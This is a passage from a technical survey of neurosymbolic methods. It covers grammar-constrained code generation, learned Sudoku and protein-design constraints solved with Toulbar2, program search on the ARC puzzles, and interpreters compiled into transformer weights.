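| Earlier tool for TypeScript | Not applicable | 96% |

One model, constrained only by a grammar, wrote an English sentence announcing its answer, and the grammar accepted it as a series of function calls. ChopChop rejects the sentence because its words refer to variables that don't exist in the original program. The grammar made TypeScript results worse because it covered only part of the language and blocked correct code outside that part. ChopChop has the same limitation, and the earlier tool probably did better because it covers more of the language.

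On Nagy and colleagues' hardware, CodeLlama-13B took 81 milliseconds per token without constraints, and checking TypeScript added 107 to 173 milliseconds. They call overheads of this size a very small price, but the model took two to three times as long with checking. They also describe their implementation as relatively unoptimised.

### When a checker makes programs worse

A program that compiles can still give wrong answers. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 with and without the TypeScript tool that leads the table, and counted how many of their programs passed all their unit tests. In most settings, the models did better without the tool. Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of the six, passed on 82.3% of one set of problems without it and 72.3% with it.

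The main reason is that the tool rejects some valid programs. In one problem, the program must count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Without constraints, a model calls a function named isPalindrome and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows. The tool doesn't support calls to functions defined later, so it blocks the rest of the name after "is". The model then completes the name as isNaN, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number, and the program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases the model repeats itself until time runs out. Without constraints, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the tool would have rejected 982 of them.

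Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write programs that the tool accepts. For Qwen2.5-32B, this closed about half of the gap between constrained and unconstrained programs, leaving them at roughly 77% and 82%. For the smallest model, it closed the gap on the same problems, but mostly by making the unconstrained programs worse. A checker that accepts the whole language works better. One for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, improved results by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Removing features from that checker lowered results by as much as 97%.

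Even a perfect checker changes the relative probabilities of a model's valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. A model that assigns all strings equal probability should produce each valid one with probability 1/17. But its first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar allows both. After a 0, the checker forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes up half the time.

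A semantic probabilistic layer avoids this distortion because it divides by the total probability of all valid complete outputs. Computing that total is impractical for a language model, which would have to include every valid text. One alternative, ASAp, samples repeatedly and learns from dead ends. In Özgü and colleagues' tests on 14 small grammars, it took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking. On a full grammar for database queries, a single output took about 84 minutes.

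Their own method, SHIM, trains a small model in advance to estimate how likely each token is to lead to valid text. These estimates bring the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking does, at nearly the same speed. Since SHIM only reweights tokens the checker allows, errors in its estimates can't produce invalid output. On database queries, it improved on masking in three of the four examples and did worse in the other. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during training and rewards the model for complete outputs, so the model itself can learn which allowed tokens lead to good results.

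## Learning the constraints and solving them exactly: Sudoku and protein design

Training penalties, shields and constrained decoding all need someone to write down the rule. A system can instead learn the rule from solved examples and pass it to a solver, which applies it to new problems. Sudoku is the usual test. The training data contain only unsolved grids and their solutions, without the rule that each row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9.

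### SATNet and the leaked labels

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) is an early system of this kind, now of historical interest. It builds a solver into a neural network as a layer. The solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible. SATNet replaces these values with continuous ones, so the solution changes smoothly and gradient descent can learn the clauses, but the solver is only approximate. SATNet solved at least 95% of easy Sudokus, which had an average of 36 hints (digits filled in at the start), and 86% of Sudokus with 17 hints, the fewest that can determine a unique solution.

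SATNet solved 63.2% of visual Sudoku grids, in which the hints are MNIST images, but its training data included the correct digit for every image. The score had seemed impressive because even a reader with 99.2% accuracy gets all 36 hints right only about 75% of the time. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found that the solved grid used as the training label also included the hint cells. Without labels for those cells, SATNet solved 0%. Unlike DeepProbLog, which learns to read digits from sums, SATNet had not learned to read them from the rules of the puzzle. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, got visual Sudoku to work without the hint labels by first training the digit reader on unlabelled images.

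### Surrogate gradients

An exact solver, like the adder in the digit task, gives no useful gradient. Marra and colleagues describe two substitutes, called surrogate gradients. I-MLE compares the solver's solutions for randomly altered scores, while black-box differentiation alters the scores in the direction that should correct the error.

Suppose a network predicts costs of 3 and 4 for two routes, and the solver picks the first although the second is correct. Black-box differentiation adds 1 to the first cost, subtracts 1 from the second, and runs the solver again. With costs of 4 and 3, the solver picks the second route, so the method trains the network to raise the first cost and lower the second. If the predictions had been 3 and 10, the same change would not have altered the solver's choice, and the network would have learned nothing from this example.

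These methods call the solver at least once for every training example, which is slow when the problem is hard. Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023), in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, trained a Sudoku system this way with an exact solver, and each run took two to three days. Solving was especially slow early in training. An untrained network produces random costs, and the solver couldn't finish problems with such costs in a reasonable time, so they had to begin with grids that had only 20 empty cells.

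### Learning "not equal" on a 4-by-4 grid

Their alternative uses the solver only after training. For every pair of cells, a network takes their coordinates and produces a table with a penalty for each combination of digits. A complete grid's total penalty is the sum of the matching entries from all the tables. The exact solver, Toulbar2, fills in the hints and finds the completion with the lowest total penalty.

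A 4-by-4 Sudoku, with digits from 1 to 4 and 2-by-2 boxes, shows how the tables come to contain the rules. It has 120 pairs of cells, of which 56 share a row, column or box. Take a solved grid with the rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321. Training asks the system to predict each cell from all the others:

P(cell = v) = e^(−m(v)) / Σ e^(−m(u)), summed over all digits u

Here m(v) is the total cost of putting v in the cell, given the digits in the other cells. The loss is the sum of −ln P for the correct digits. This is the pseudo-likelihood, which Julian Besag introduced in 1975. Computing it means comparing only four digits at a time, whereas computing the probability of the whole grid would require a sum over 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) grids.

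At first all costs are 0, so each digit has probability 0.25. The top-left cell contains a 1 and the cell to its right a 2. In the table for these two cells, the entry "1 and 2" affects the predictions of both cells. Each prediction contributes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to the slope of the loss, which makes 1.5 in total, so training lowers that cost. The entries "2 and 2", "3 and 2" and "4 and 2" affect only the prediction of the top-left cell. Their slope is −0.25, so training raises those costs. Other solved grids have a 3 or a 4 to the left of the 2, and they lower the corresponding entries again. No solved grid has two 2s in a row, so nothing in the data ever lowers "2 and 2". A small penalty on non-zero costs pulls the unneeded entries to 0, and the table ends up looking like this (the 5 is illustrative):

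| | Right cell 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left cell 1** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The table gives a penalty of 5 when both cells hold the same digit and 0 otherwise, so it encodes "not equal". A table of zeros means that no rule connects the two cells. In Futoshiki, a puzzle with "greater than" signs between some cells, the table for two cells with a sign between them also has positive penalties on one side of the diagonal.

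### Why some cells must be hidden

With the plain pseudo-likelihood, the system solved no test grids. Suppose training has already learned the row tables, with a cost of 5 for equal digits, while the column and box tables are still zero. The rest of the top row is 2, 3 and 4, so the top-left cell is a 1 with probability 0.98, and each other digit has probability 0.0066. The third cell in the first column is a 2. In the table that links this cell to the top-left one, the slope for "2 and 2" is now −0.0066, 38 times weaker than before. The column rule gets almost no training signal because the row already determines the answer. But in an unsolved puzzle most of the row is empty, so the solver needs every rule.

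The remedy is a loss called E-PLL, which ignores a random set of cells in each prediction. The E stands for Emmental, the cheese with holes. If the loss hides the 2 in the top row, 1 and 2 both fit the row, and each gets a probability of about 0.5. The slope for the column entry becomes −0.5, so training can learn the column rule. For full-size Sudoku, Defresne and colleagues hid 10 of the other 80 cells. Hiding as many as 70 also worked in nearly all runs, though training usually took longer.

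### Sudoku from 100 solved grids

In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 22,000 weights on 100 solved Sudoku grids. Training took 215 seconds on average. After each of ten training runs, the system solved all 1,000 test grids, each with 17 hints. Two earlier neural networks needed 180,000 grids and more than 50 hours to reach about 97%.

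They also checked the rules themselves. Starting with the highest cost, they turned each learned cost into a strict prohibition if the training grids never contained that pair of digits, and stopped at the first contradiction. This produced exactly the 810 "not equal" rules of Sudoku. Recovering the rules is better evidence than any test score, because an exact solver with the right rules will solve every Sudoku given enough time. The 2023 system with the solver in the loop also solved every test grid, but its tables left out some rules that follow from the others.

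A learned rule can also be false, and an exact solver will enforce it anyway. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a system that learns by counting pairs of digits in solved grids and noting which never occur. It found all 7,290 forbidden pairs (nine for each of the 810 rules), plus 3 permitted pairs that were missing by chance. Keeping those 3 would have ruled out the true solutions to 4.0% of the test puzzles sampled. Counting is much less reliable with little data. In 100 random grids, a permitted pair of digits in two unrelated cells has roughly a 29% chance of never appearing, so counting would produce more than 50,000 false rules. E-PLL probably avoids these false rules because one small network produces all the tables and the penalty discourages unneeded costs.

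Explicit rules can be combined after training. In the same work, the system used only the rules of standard Sudoku and solved none of 200 X-Sudoku puzzles, in which both diagonals must also contain every digit. After it learned the diagonal rules separately, using other grids, it combined the two sets of rules and solved all 200.

Learning Sudoku from typed digits doesn't require a neural network. Defresne and colleagues list a purely symbolic method from 2023 that learned the rules from 200 grids in about half a minute. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) describes a newer hybrid, in which a transformer classifies examples for a symbolic rule learner. The hybrid has not yet been shown to scale to very large problems.

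The network becomes useful when the hints are images. The E-PLL system converts the digit reader's scores into costs, so the solver can reject a reading that conflicts with the rules. VLC can't do this because it passes on only the best guess. On SATNet's images, with the leaked labels, the 2023 system solved 94.1% of grids. On harder grids and without hint labels, the later version solved 92% to 93%, although its reader got every hint right in only about 70% of grids. This version does call the solver during training, to fill in the missing labels.

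A basic limitation of the method is that its tables cover only two variables at a time. They can't express the XOR of three bits, for example, because any two of the bits can take every combination of values. Extra hidden variables could get around this, but Defresne and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Small recursive networks on the hardest Sudokus

Recent end-to-end systems apply one small network many times. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), has 5 million weights in two layers. It keeps a working state and a draft answer, and in each cycle it updates the state six times and then the answer once. One puzzle takes 336 passes through the network. Reusing layers made a large difference when *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared several designs on hard Sudokus. A plain transformer solved almost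 none, while two transformers that reuse their layers solved about half.

The standard test is Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training puzzles, each with 1,000 altered copies, and 422,786 test puzzles. The table combines results from several papers, so the amount of computation varies widely across them.

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025), 27 million weights | 55.0% |
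| TRM (2025), 5 million weights | 87.4% |
| STRM (2026), a simplified TRM | 91.2% |
| STRM with four times as many steps per puzzle | 96.7% |
| Probabilistic TRM (2026), which picks the best of many noisy attempts | 98.75% |
| Recurrent diffusion network (2026), 10,000 steps per puzzle | 99.90% |
| E-PLL with Toulbar2 | 100% |

The 99.90% comes from Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*. Their network turns noise into a solution step by step, using a hidden state to carry information from one step to the next. The E-PLL system trained in under three minutes on only 10 puzzles, with 99 altered copies of each.

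Networks now come close to the exact solver, but they can still overfit the training puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that TRM's average accuracy on test puzzles fell from 88.3% to 77.3% late in training. Without the averaging that stabilises it, STRM solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles.

Defresne and colleagues argue that a few rules are much easier to learn than a direct mapping from puzzles to solutions. Yes-or-no tables for all pairs of cells have 262,440 entries, most of them zero, whereas there are 10⁸¹ ways to fill in a grid or leave its cells blank. A recursive network must also learn how to search, while Toulbar2 already includes search methods developed over decades. The comparison also favours the hybrid because Sudoku's rules happen to fit its tables exactly. The recursive design is more flexible.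 TRM also finds the shortest path in about 94% of difficult 30-by-30 mazes, where the requirement that the squares form a connected route is not a rule about pairs of squares.

A few lines of code can catch a wrong Sudoku answer by checking the rows, columns and boxes. With such a check, a network that solves 99.9% of puzzles may be good enough, but the check requires someone to write the rules that the network was meant to learn.

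### Designing proteins under extra constraints

Nobody can write down the full rules for proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and it folds into a shape that depends on their order. Designers often choose the shape first and then look for a sequence that folds into it. The positions in the chain correspond to Sudoku cells and the amino acids to digits, but combinations of amino acids are penalized to varying degrees rather than allowed or forbidden.

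*A Generative Neuro‐Symbolic AI for Protein Sequence Design* (Defresne, Dessaux and colleagues, 2026) describes EffieDes, a system whose network was trained with E-PLL on known proteins. The network predicts a 20-by-20 cost table for each pair of positions less than 1.5 nanometres apart, and Toulbar2's algorithms search for a sequence with a low total cost. The paper compares EffieDes with ProteinMPNN, a widely used neural network that chooses amino acids one at a time and can't revise earlier choices. Designers can add constraints to EffieDes's search without retraining its network.

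One constraint limited how many kinds of amino acid a protein could use. For a small barrel-shaped protein, the best unconstrained sequence used 12 kinds, and the solver found symmetrical sequences with 7, 6 or 5. ESMFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, predicted the intended shape for nearly all the designs with 7 kinds, but AlphaFold2, another such program, gave mixed results. The study reports no laboratory test of these designs.

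The main laboratory test used a bacterial protein whose copies join in rings of six. The task was to design two versions, A and B, that form mixed rings without joining copies of themselves. Bacteria produced each pair with attached fragments of a fluorescent protein that light up when A and B join. Twelve of the 14 EffieDes pairs gave a clear signal, compared with 2 of the 10 ProteinMPNN pairs. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of EffieDes only about 0.2% of the time. The fluorescence doesn't measure how often A or B joins copies of itself.

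The EffieDes designs favoured mixed rings more strongly than ProteinMPNN's designs did, according to ProteinMPNN's own scoring. This suggests that ProteinMPNN was limited more by choosing amino acids one at a time than by what it had learned about proteins.

Defresne and colleagues also designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against a variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, with the added constraint that the designs had to differ from each other. Of nine candidates tested in the laboratory, the one from EffieDes bound to its target and the eight from ProteinMPNN did not. This is weak evidence about the two methods, because only one EffieDes design was tested and it started from one of the three most stable structures that the ProteinMPNN designs had already produced in simulations. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. Two of them advise a protein-design company and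 hold shares in it.

Protein cost tables are harder to read than Sudoku's, because they contain hundreds of graded preferences instead of a clear "not equal". A reader can still use them to see which pairs of positions raise a sequence's cost, and whether those pairs lie within one protein or between two. For large proteins, EffieDes uses a faster approximate search, without proving that the result is the best sequence. Even a proven optimum is best only according to the learned costs, so a design can satisfy every constraint and still fail in the laboratory.

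## Learning that outputs a program: the ARC puzzles

The Sudoku system learned tables of costs and used a hand-written solver for the search. In program induction, the system learns the program itself. It finds source code that turns each input in a few examples into the matching output, and an ordinary interpreter then runs that code on new inputs. The code is as exact as a hand-written program, and a person can read it, but it may be the wrong program because more than one rule usually fits a few examples.

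The best-known test is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to six. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a test grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and each puzzle has far too few examples to train a network in the ordinary way. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, leaves out puzzles that a computer could solve by trying every short program, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules.

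### Four programs for one puzzle

A made-up puzzle, much easier than those in ARC, shows how the search works. Each digit stands for a colour, with 0 for black, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 100 / 200 / 000 | 001 / 002 / 000 |
| Example 2 | 030 / 400 / 000 | 030 / 004 / 000 |
| Test | 5600 / 0070 | ? |

Suppose a system proposes four programs and runs each on the examples.

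- "Turn the grid upside down by rotating it half a turn" gives 000 / 002 / 001 on the first example, so the system rejects it.
- "Move every coloured cell two columns to the right" gets the first example right. On the second it pushes the 3 off the grid, so the system rejects it too.
- "Reverse each row" gets both right.
- "Swap the first and last columns" also gets both right.

The last two programs give the same output for any three-column grid, so three-column examples cannot distinguish them. On the test grid, which has four columns, reversing each row gives 0065 / 0700, while swapping the outer columns gives 0605 / 0070. At least one of these outputs is wrong, although both programs fit every example.

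A worse program would also pass if it stored the two example grids with their outputs, returned the stored output when the input matched a stored grid, and returned a black grid for everything else. This program has learned nothing, but testing it on the examples can't show this. It is long, however, and grows with every example. A rule that produced the examples usually stays the same length however many there are, which is the main reason for preferring short programs.

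A common way to express the preference for shorter programs is to give each program that reproduces every example a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, and all others a weight of zero. If "reverse" takes 10 bits and "swap" takes 14, "reverse" gets 16 times the weight, or 94% of the total for the two. "Reverse" is also shorter in Python, where it is `row[::-1]` and "swap" is `row[-1:] + row[1:-1] + row[:1]`, so the preference matches most people's intuition here. But length depends on the language, and "swap" could be shorter in one that had a single instruction for swapping the outer columns and none for reversing a row. The person who made the puzzle may also have meant the longer rule.

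Some systems don't measure length. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one in which language models write Python programs. The system ranks the programs by how many examples they reproduce exactly, then merges those that produce the same test grid. If two programs tie, the one written first ranks higher. ARC allows two answers per test grid, so such a system could submit both answers to the made-up puzzle.

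### Writing a program or predicting the grid

A network can also predict the output grid directly, without writing a program. ARC Prize, which runs the annual ARC contest, calls this transduction. Li, Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They trained two copies of the same language model on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to output grids.

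The two copies solved different puzzles. The program writer did better on rules that needed precise computation, such as counting, or several steps. Direct prediction did better on perceptual rules that are easy to see but awkward to code, such as cleaning up a noisy pattern. Together they solved more than either did alone. The combined system used a program's output if the program reproduced all the examples, and otherwise used the predicted grid. This order makes sense because a program, unlike a predicted grid, can be tested on the examples first.

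Writing instructions in English is a middle way between writing programs and end-to-end learning. Jeremy Berman's Python-writing system solved 53.6% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He then replaced Python with English, as he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. The language model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions per puzzle, and the system tests them on the examples. If none is perfect, it revises the best five separately and then writes five new ones from the strongest attempts, for up to 40 in all. More rules are short in English than in Python, such as "clean up the pattern". But English is less exact, because only a language model can carry out the instructions, and it may interpret them differently on the test grid than on the examples.

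### Libraries that grow

Trying every program becomes impractical as programs get longer. With 20 instructions to choose from, there are about 10¹³ programs of ten instructions, and a computer testing a million per second would need almost four months to try them all. If two useful five-instruction sequences were added as named instructions, a program that ran one after the other would be two instructions long, and there would be 22² = 484 programs of that length to try.

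DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, made this idea well known. It solves the problems it can, finds pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and adds them to a library as new instructions. It also trains a network to predict which instructions a new problem needs. It learned to sort lists this way, by building on functions it had found earlier, such as one that returns the largest element. Pang's *Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) applies the approach to ARC, using a language model to write the programs and expanding the library as it solves puzzles.

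### AlexNot, a search with no network

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how far search can get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, keeps a population of candidate programs, changes and recombines them, and favours those that compress the examples best, so both errors and length count against a program. Hand-written pattern-matchers for the kinds of basic ideas ARC's rules use steer the search towards promising changes. AlexNot returns a weighted range of answers, as in the 94-to-6 split above, and a person can read every step.

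AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three contest entries of 2025, and it is slightly above the third-place score of 12.64%. However, those entries were tested on hidden puzzles. AlexNot's makers could study the public puzzles while writing its pattern-matchers, so it might do worse on puzzles they couldn't see.

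A combination of AlexNot and NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC predicts grids directly. NVIDIA explains that its researchers, who built NVARC, used large models to generate synthetic puzzles before the contest, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them, and let it train further on each new puzzle's examples during the contest. NVARC alone scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025), so AlexNot appears to add 7.5 points at almost no cost.

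The 7.5-point gap is uncertain. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the "semi-private" set is used for the live leaderboard and the "private" set for the final ranking. ARC Prize lists NVARC's 24.03% as a private score, while NVIDIA describes it as a public-leaderboard score. If ARC Prize is right, the two scores being compared come from different puzzles, and the gap amounts to only nine puzzles. If each set is treated as a random draw, the gap has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods together beat either alone. The result fits that conclusion, as does the older finding by Li and colleagues, but adding a second neural system to NVARC might have helped as much. Testing that combination on the same puzzles would help to settle the question.

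### From 24% to 91%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose so fast in 2026 that AlexNot is now interesting for its cost and readability rather than its score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that an entry called Fields Model won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private set, and that four teams passed 85%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize has given both 60% and 75% as the average human score.

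At least some of the best systems write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which several agents built on an open language model write and test programs in separate workspaces. Another component inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a score of 95% for a method in which Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly improves its code, and 34% for the same method with an open model.

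| System | What it produces | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Program | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC | Grid | 24.03% | Private, per ARC Prize |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both | 31.53% | Live leaderboard |
| Frieder's agents | Programs, then revised grids | 87.22% | Live leaderboard |

Some systems that wrote programs still solved few or no puzzles. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) describes three months of work that ended with two puzzles solved on the semi-private set, or 1.67%. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025), a network guided the search for programs and kept training on each puzzle, but the system solved none of the private puzzles. Running code on the examples can only reject wrong programs, so a person or model still has to propose the right one. Better language models probably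 explain much of the improvement since then, though Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together.

Familiarity with the format may have helped too. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt never mentioned ARC or colours. The hidden puzzles have new rules, but a model trained on many public puzzles has learned what kinds of rules are likely.

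Frieder's revision step also makes answers harder to inspect. If the system submits a program's output grid unchanged, anyone can reproduce it by rerunning the program. Once another component can change the grid, the program no longer fully explains the answer.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

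*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness (the software around a language model that manages its memory and tools). In Schema, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects, then writes a program that describes the game by predicting what each action will do. It tests the program against everything that has happened so far and revises it when a prediction fails. Once the program works, the model can use it to plan without using up actions in the real game.

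GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. This is strong evidence that the harness as a whole helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing programs, because Schema also changes how the model keeps and uses its history. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. A similar system, Tycho, solved all the public games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

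A newer model then reached the top, apparently without running any code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results on the semi-private games. With a standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Faisal reports the same pattern for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% and 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

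Astra's notes look like code. In one game, it planned changes to coloured mechanisms by writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". But no interpreter runs this shorthand, and its meaning depends entirely on how the model interprets it, so it probably wouldn't count as symbolic by Mättas and colleagues' standard.

In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and it wrote programs. For a maze with guards and patrols, it built one solver for navigation, another for combat and a third for the patrols' movements, plus a script that compared predictions with what happened. So the strongest models can write programs for these games but don't seem to need them for a high score. A program adds a statement of the rules that someone else can run, and that will fail visibly when the game does something it didn't predict.

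### Program search outside puzzles

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same loop to problems in mathematics and engineering. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round.

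One result was a procedure for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. The check was much stronger than in ARC, because expanding the procedure algebraically confirms that it gives the correct product for all possible entries. Testing it only on a few example matrices would have left doubt about whether it worked on others, as with the three-column grids.

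Most engineering problems have no such complete check. AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for assigning computing jobs to Google's machines, which Google says recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Engineers could read the rule before using it, but a good score on past workloads doesn't prove that the rule will suit future ones.

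## Programs compiled into a transformer's weights

The programs that solve ARC puzzles run on an ordinary interpreter, outside the network that wrote them. A program can also run inside a network if someone sets the weights so that the network's arithmetic carries out the instructions. That part of the network needs no training. This design belongs to the last of Kautz's types, Neuro[Symbolic].

Most of this work uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers process each token's numbers separately.

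RASP, a small programming language from 2021, consists of operations that a transformer can perform. Tracr (2023) compiles RASP programs into weights, which gives interpretability researchers networks whose algorithm they already know, and ALTA added loops to this approach. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues fed a transformer's output back in as its next input. They showed that this "looped transformer" can run any program written with a single type of instruction, which subtracts and then jumps if the result isn't positive. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the looped design to 22 instructions in eight layers, enough to run a Snake game and a Sudoku solver compiled from C.

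A feed-forward layer can make an exact yes-or-no decision with two simple units. Each computes relu(a), which equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number z and a threshold θ,

[z ≥ θ] = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In decimal addition, a column produces a carry when its digits add up to at least 10. For a column total of 12 the formula gives 3 − 2 = 1, and for 9 it gives 0 − 0 = 0. But the formula works only if z is a whole number. If rounding errors turn the 9 into 9.5, it gives a carry of 0.5 instead of 0.

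### A WebAssembly interpreter in seven layers

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer, built at the company Percepta, that uses only 36 numbers per token. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ programs can be compiled to. The program is supplied as tokens, so the same weights can run any program.

To add 3 and 5, the program puts each number on a stack, a pile from which later instructions take the most recent items. It then adds the top two numbers and outputs the result. As it runs, the network writes a trace in which each number takes four tokens, one per byte, and a fifth token records the change in the stack's height.

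| Instruction | Network writes | Change in height | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 3 on the stack | 03 00 00 00 | +1 | 3 |
| Put 5 on the stack | 05 00 00 00 | +1 | 3, 5 |
| Add | 08 00 00 00 | −1 | 8 |
| Output | out(08) | | |

The network can't edit what it has written, so it must compute the current state of the stack from the trace. The addition requires the stack's height. An attention head that gives equal weight to all earlier changes in height returns their average, and multiplying that by the number of changes gives the current height. Here the two changes average 1, so the height is 2. The numbers to add are therefore at positions 2 and 1, and other heads look them up.

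### Finding a value by its address

An attention head compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token. It multiplies the matching numbers in the query and the key, adds up the products, and uses the total as that token's score. In Percepta's design, the head then returns the value stored with the highest-scoring key. A value at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a search for address i uses the query (i, 1), so

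score = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The first term, i², is the same for every key. The second is zero only when j = i, so the matching address always wins. For i = 3 the scores are:

| Address j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Ordinary attention turns the scores into weights with a softmax and returns a weighted average of the stored values. With these scores, address 3 would get a weight of 56% and addresses 2 and 4 about 21% each, so the head would return a mixture. Percepta's design requires the head to return only the value with the highest score.

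Even with a strict maximum, a problem arises when a program writes to the same address twice. In the trace above, position 1 holds 3 and later 8. Both entries have the same key, so they tie, and Tzamos states that a head averages tied values, which would give 5.5. The system must select the later entry, but Tzamos doesn't explain how. One solution would be to add a bonus, growing slightly with time, to the second number of each key. As long as the bonus stays below 1, the gap between the best score and the next, it can't cause the head to select the wrong address.

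### Why two-dimensional keys are fast

A standard transformer computes a score for every earlier token each time it writes a new one, so each step takes longer than the last. After a million tokens, one attention head has computed about 500 billion scores.

When keys have only two numbers, there is a shortcut for finding the highest-scoring one. Each key is a point in a plane, the query is a direction, and the highest-scoring key is the point furthest in that direction. This point always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Along the relevant side of the outline, the scores rise to the maximum and then fall, like the row of scores in the table. A search can therefore compare two neighbouring points in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the maximum, and repeat. A million points take about 20 rounds.

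Percepta's network splits its 36 numbers among 18 heads, two per head, so that every head can use this search. Three numbers per head would also work, but the search quickly loses its advantage beyond that.

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The system also ran a compiled Sudoku solver with 100% accuracy on hard puzzles, and solved a famously difficult one by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. Unlike networks that learn Sudoku from examples, this one has no learned knowledge of the puzzle. It runs a solver that somebody wrote, so its answers are correct if the solver is correct and the transformer executes every instruction correctly.

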